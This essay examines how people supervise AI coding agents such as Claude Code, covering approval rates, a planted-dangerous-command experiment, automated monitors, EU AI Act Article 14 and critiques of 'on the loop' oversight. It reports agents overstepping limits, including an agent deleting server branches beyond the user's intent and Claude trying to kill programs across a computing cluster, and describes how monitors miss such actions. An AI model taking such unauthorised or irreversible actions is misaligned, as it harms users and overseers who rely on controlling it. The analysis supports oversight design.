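People move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users.

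Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. Part of the rise may come from the change of mode, because people who approve each step can refuse a bad one and have less need to interrupt. But if sessions are equally long, the change of mode explains the whole rise only if people interrupt about 21 percent of turns when the agent runs by itself and 1 percent when it asks first. That gap is very large, so experienced users probably monitor more actively or give the agent harder tasks.

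People mostly interrupt an agent to steer it. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in roughly 4.5 percent of turns, but pushed back after it had finished in about 46 percent. Pushing back after the agent finishes is soon enough to fix draft code that nobody uses yet, but too late to stop a command that has already deleted something.

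Asking users to approve commands is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Claude Code's users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

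Adding the testers to the automated check would have helped very little. The check blocked 937 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers should have caught about 16.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who approve each step are formally in the loop but pay too little attention to what they approve. Giving up such approvals may reduce safety only slightly. The experiment did not test how many dangerous commands people stop by watching, as an on-the-loop user must.

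People review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of permission requests. In a survey of 21 experienced users in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. A plan that listed 12 branches to delete from the server would probably have revealed the misunderstanding between the developer and the agent, and it would have required one approval instead of many.

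### Four conditions from the cockpit

Supervision works in a cockpit largely because pilots know the automation's modes, train for the job, follow agreed procedures and usually have time to correct a mistake. People who supervise coding agents meet these conditions unevenly.

An agent's permission mode shows the user only which actions need approval, whereas an autopilot's mode shows what the autopilot will do. The rules also differ between products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask before every action, agents that ask only before leaving a closed-off working area, and agents that ask once about a whole plan. Users can also misjudge their own settings. An agent allowed to run Python scripts without asking can do almost anything, including delete branches, even though the permission sounds narrow. Its user may wrongly believe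 that approval prompts still protect the server, just as the Asiana pilot wrongly believed that the autothrottle still protected his speed.

Nobody needs a licence to run a coding agent, but expertise helps. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people with more knowledge of the subject succeeded more often, although the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. But finishing a task takes different skills from catching a rare dangerous action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kind of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't (70 percent compared with 43 percent). The difference remained after the study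 adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more freely.

Supervisors have time to correct most mistakes. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions on its public interface are irreversible. But agents take many actions, and if each of 100 actions independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be about 55 percent. Most irreversible actions would be harmless, such as a routine email to a customer, but some would not. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to kill programs across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster, and an automated check stopped it.

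Agreed procedures for supervision are the condition that AI agents meet least. Airlines decide in advance when the monitoring pilot should take the controls, while developers mostly make their own rules. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy people gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Autonomy depended more on the developer than on the activity, with differences between developers explaining 27.6 percent of the variation and differences between activities only 2.1 percent. Teams could provide much of the missing procedure with little effort by agreeing which actions need approval and recording what agents do, as only 20 percent of the developers did.

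### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these conditions for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Its rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

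This general rule does not require a person to approve every decision, so supervision from on the loop can satisfy it. The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter and requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

A stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". If someone stops an agent halfway through moving customer records between databases, some records may end up in neither database. The designer has to plan for that, for example by keeping the originals until the move is complete.

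Article 14 also requires that supervisors be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is probably the weakest remedy, given how the developers who knew about incidents behaved. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If an employer expects a reviewer to check 200 decisions an hour, the reviewer has 18 seconds for each, even if the provider has warned about the bias.

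These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For systems embedded in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An ordinary coding assistant will probably fall outside the high-risk categories anyway.

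### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that laws like this one use "oversight" too loosely. The paper uses "control" for operational measures that prevent failures, either beforehand or in real time. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and it finds failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. It can prevent a failure only if it leads to control in time.

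In the branch example, restricting an account so that it can't delete anything from the server is a form of control, and so is a developer stopping the command before it runs. Reading the log the next day and restoring the branches is oversight. By these definitions, the stop button in Article 14 is a means of control, although the article is titled "Human oversight". In the session logs, people corrected agents after a turn (oversight) about ten times as often as they interrupted one (control).

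Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee an AI's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do. Wu and colleagues' survey gives this view some support, since half the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Tests can catch some faults, and the doubt applies much more to subtle faults than to a command that plainly deletes a branch.

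They also think that scales of automation reflect a misreading of Boyd. The scales place a person inside or outside a single loop and focus on deciding and acting at the expense of orientation. A faster stop key won't help a developer who has lost track of what the agent is trying to do, because that is a problem of orientation.

### Teaming instead of supervising

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, doubt that supervision alone can control systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind agents such as Claude Code. Supervisory control means dividing the work in advance and having a person step in when something goes wrong, which they call negative control. This is hard with foundation models because they process more than a person can follow and are poor at recognising their own limits. They can also behave differently from one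 occasion to the next, so a supervisor can't easily tell what abnormal behaviour looks like.

Tsamados and colleagues prefer positive control, in which the person contributes throughout and the division of work changes as the task does. The person and the system need a shared understanding of the task, good communication, commitments that make each other's next action predictable, and conventions that develop through working together. An agent working this way would show the developer which branches it considered old, point out that some were on the server, and ask whether to include them. After a few such jobs, it would have learned that this developer never means to include branches on the server.

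The session logs offer some indirect support. When developers and agents both wrote part of the code, the median cost was $0.92 per 100 lines, compared with $2.71 when the agent wrote nearly all of it. The shared code also introduced about a third as many security flaws per line. But people may share different tasks from those they hand over, and writing code together is not quite the same as sharing control. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns in these logs, but considerably more often in Anthropic's own data.

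Teaming needs partners that are predictable and recognize their limits, and Tsamados and colleagues say that foundation models do not meet either requirement. They acknowledge that developing a shared picture of the task is probably the hardest part, and that most tests of teaming have been short laboratory simulations. A team still needs someone who can stop a dangerous action. Teaming seems more promising as a way to help a person understand a problem sooner than as a replacement for a human veto.

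### Does "on the loop" promise too much?

Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen attack the phrase itself in Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021). They contrast today's systems with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that warnings of a nuclear attack were false. Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, while automated systems now decide in milliseconds. Their argument has seven premises:

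1. No single person can understand the whole system, including its sensors, data and model.
2. Few people can examine its code while it runs.
3. People who watch autonomous systems get bored.
4. Many systems are too fast and complex for anyone to challenge in time.
5. Supervising from a distance adds delays and leaves out information.
6. The people with access are a narrow group and may lack the power to override the system.
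7. The skills needed to question it fade as automation spreads.

They conclude that being on the loop "will almost certainly not" let anyone pause, reflect and stop a machine as Petrov could.

The premise about understanding is true, but supervisors need less understanding than it implies. Pilots don't know every line of an autopilot's software, but they do need to recognise a dangerous situation and have a safe response to it. Similarly, a developer who sees a delete command addressed to the server can stop it without knowing anything about neural networks.

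People also don't need to examine code while it is running if the agent can wait. Agents act in separate steps, and software can pause them between steps for as long as a person needs, which isn't possible with an aircraft in flight.

The testers' decline to 5 percent suggests that boredom is a problem, though the drone supervisors who kept looking back at their screens did well. An automated monitor can partly compensate for this problem, because its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

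Speed is the strongest premise, but designers can often change the timing. Suppose deletions take effect only after 10 minutes, and the developer checks the list of pending deletions every 5. Even if noticing takes the full 5 minutes, understanding takes 1 minute and cancelling takes 10 seconds, the developer has nearly 4 minutes to spare. However, any work that depends on the deletion has to wait. This remedy doesn't work in air defence, where the speed of the incoming missile determines how much time there is to respond.

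Distance matters most for machines that can't safely stop, such as a drone that loses its radio link. A software agent can safely halt when it loses contact with its supervisor, unless it's halfway through a task such as transferring customer records.

Slower actions and better monitors don't change who supervises an AI system. They don't give the people it affects a say, or protect an employee whose manager expects every request to be approved. This is a serious objection to how organisations choose and treat supervisors, but it doesn't show that supervision is impossible.

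The 747 pilots' trouble with navigation suggests that the premise about skills is partly right. About half of the developers in Wu's survey sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem or practise a skill, which may slow the decline in their skills if they have time to do it before their deadlines.

Of the possible remedies, limiting the task depends least on anyone's attention. An agent whose account can't delete branches on the server can't make this mistake, no matter how fast it works or how bored its user is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, regardless of its capability. But if the agent can't delete branches, a person must, and users tend to loosen restrictions that get in their way.

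Automated monitors still miss some unauthorised actions. An early version of Claude Code's check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. The user is best placed to settle that question, since only they know whether "old branches" included those on the server. The monitor could sensibly pick out the few dangerous actions and ask the user about only those. People might read rare, specific questions more carefully than routine ones, but nobody has shown this yet.

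Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then gets control back just when the work has become difficult, the problem Bainbridge described. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Petrov's case supports this more limited defence of supervision because he had time and understood how the warning system could go wrong. Designers can give some supervisors both, so Leins and Kaspersen go too far in rejecting supervision from on the loop in general, though they are right about fast systems with few limits. They would rather ask first whether automation suits the task. It may well not suit a task in which an agent could delete a team's only copy of its work.
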